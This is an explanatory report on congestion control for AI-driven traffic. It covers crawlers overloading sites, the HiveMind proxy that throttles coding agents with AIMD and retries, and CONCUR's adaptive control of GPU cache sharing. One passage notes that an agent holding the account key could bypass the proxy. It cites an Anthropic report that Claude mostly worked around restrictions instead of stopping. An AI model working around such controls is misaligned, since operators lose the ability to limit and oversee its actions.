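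### Sites that crawlers have overloaded

Many operators of public websites report that bots slow down or crash their servers. *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, 2026) describes data-scraping bots that have at times made academic library sites unusable for students and researchers. *Bots Attacking & Scraping Library Catalogs* (Stroshane, 2026) says that the American Library Association has received reports of bots running automated catalogue searches. *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots* (Girdwood, 2026) reports that even a small news site can attract large numbers of bots.

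A crawler could request pages no faster than a person does and still put more load on a site, because the load depends on which pages are requested as well as how many. Chen and colleagues cite figures from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, in which bots account for about 35 per cent of page views but over 65 per cent of the most resource-intensive requests. People tend to read the same popular pages, so Wikimedia keeps copies of them in regional caches. Crawlers also read obscure pages, which Wikimedia's main data centres have to supply.

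In PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026), the operator of a database with 1.5 million pages describes the site's bot traffic. Bots that the operator traced to China made 3.6 million requests in one day, or about 42 per second. Amazon's AI search crawler read 117,000 pages a day and, according to the operator, had never sent the site a visitor.

With a crawl-delay of 30 seconds, a crawler can read 2,880 pages a day, so it would need about 17 months to read PatronView once. By comparison, a TCP sender that halves its window can usually recover within seconds or minutes. The delay also doesn't limit the total load, since 1,250 addresses that each waited 30 seconds between requests could still make 3.6 million requests a day.

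Operators' accounts are good evidence that automated traffic can overwhelm a site, but they don't show what share of crawlers is responsible, because sites that have no trouble rarely publish anything about it. Operators also often can't tell whether a bot was working for an AI company, because many bots hide their names and some use another company's name.

Operators who can't tell one bot from another often restrict all of them. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) describes sites that refuse any suspected bot, give it a puzzle meant for humans or strictly limit its request rate. This weakens the incentive to behave well, because an agent that waits may get the same refusal as one that doesn't. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a new rules file with separate rate limits for different kinds of agent. Servers would enforce these limits by identifying each client.

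### A proxy that backs off for coding agents

Companies that sell access to language models also limit how many requests a customer can make, and a customer who runs several agents at once can exceed these limits by accident. On 15 April 2026, HiveMind's developers started 11 of Anthropic's Claude Code programming agents on one account and one network connection. Three of them failed, two because the connection broke and one because of a server error. Each had already used about 45,000 tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. According to *HiveMind*, the service could have handled all 11 agents one after another, and starting them five seconds apart would have prevented the failures, but the developers did not test this.

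HiveMind is a proxy, a program that receives the agents' requests and forwards them to the model provider. The agents need no changes to their code. The proxy limits how many requests can be in progress at once and adjusts the limit by AIMD:

- If the average response time is within the target, the limit rises by 0.5.
- If responses are too slow, or a request fails, the limit halves.

The proxy also monitors how much of the provider's allowance remains and pauses agents when little is left. If at least half of the recent requests have failed, it stops forwarding for ten seconds and then tries a single request. When a request fails for a temporary reason, the proxy retries it with exponential back-off or after the time given in Retry-After. The agent never receives the error and waits longer for its answer.

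The developers tested the HiveMind proxy on simulated agents and a simulated provider. With five agents, none failed with or without the proxy. With ten or more, 72 to 100 per cent failed without it, compared with 0 to 18 per cent with it. The full job took longer with the proxy because most agents without it failed early and left their work unfinished.

They then repeated the simulation of the April incident with parts of the proxy switched off.

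| Configuration | Agents that died, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Complete proxy | 0 |
| No limit on simultaneous requests | 0 |
| No AIMD | 1 |
| No retries | 7 |
| Only the limit on simultaneous requests | 9 |

Retries mattered most, but this result depends heavily on the design of the test. The simulated agents fail at the first error that reaches them, so a proxy that hides errors is almost certain to save many of them. The developers designed the agents this way because, in their experience, real agents can't recover in the middle of a task. They also argue that agents which retried on their own would all retry at the same time, but they didn't test agents that used random delays.

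The evidence for AIMD is much weaker. One agent died with AIMD switched off, but two of 11 died in the same scenario in the main tests, with the complete proxy running. Switching AIMD off therefore made less difference than rerunning the complete proxy. Tests with real models on the developers' own machines don't settle the question either, because those models queue requests internally and no agents died with or without the proxy.

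A proxy like this protects the provider only while the agents send their requests through it. An agent that can run commands and has the account's key might be able to contact the provider directly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

### AIMD for shared GPU memory

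A provider can also apply AIMD inside its own system. *CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses it to control how many agents share the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run a model. The GPUs store intermediate results for the text each agent has already processed, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess it at every step. This store, called the key-value cache, grows as an agent works. When an agent pauses to use a tool, the system may delete its stored results to make room for other agents. The GPUs then have to recompute them when the agent returns.

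With too many agents, this leads to something like congestion collapse. In one recorded run, the memory was 80 to 100 per cent full most of the time but held few of the results the system needed. Recomputing deleted results took 49 per cent of the running time. Adding agents in this state slowed the whole system.

CONCUR's controller treats the number of active agents as a congestion window. Deleting stored results corresponds to losing a packet, and recomputing them corresponds to retransmission. The controller follows three rules:

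- If less than 20 per cent of the memory is in use, it admits two more agents.
- If more than 50 per cent is in use and the system finds less than 20 per cent of the results it needs, it halves the number of active agents.
- Otherwise, it leaves the number unchanged.

The system pauses agents only between steps and keeps their place in the task. The table compares its running times, in seconds, with those of an ordinary system and of one with a fixed limit on simultaneous requests.

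| Model and batch size | No added control | Fixed request limit | CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 256, on 8 GPUs | 1,480 | 2,049 | 362 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 32, on 16 GPUs | 1,226 | 1,367 | 1,018 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 40, on 16 GPUs | 3,877 | 2,903 | 2,043 |

The largest speed-up was 4.09 times for Qwen and 1.90 times for DeepSeek. Fixed limits on the number of agents also did worse than the adaptive limit. A low fixed limit left memory unused early on, while a high one caused problems later, when each agent needed more memory.

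This is better evidence for AIMD than the HiveMind tests, because the researchers compared AIMD directly with fixed limits on real hardware. But the gains depend on the settings. When Chen and colleagues lowered the first threshold from 20 to 10 per cent in the Qwen test on eight GPUs, the run took 2,894 seconds, almost twice as long as with no added control. The agents in these tests also all belonged to one job under one operator, and none could choose to ignore a pause.
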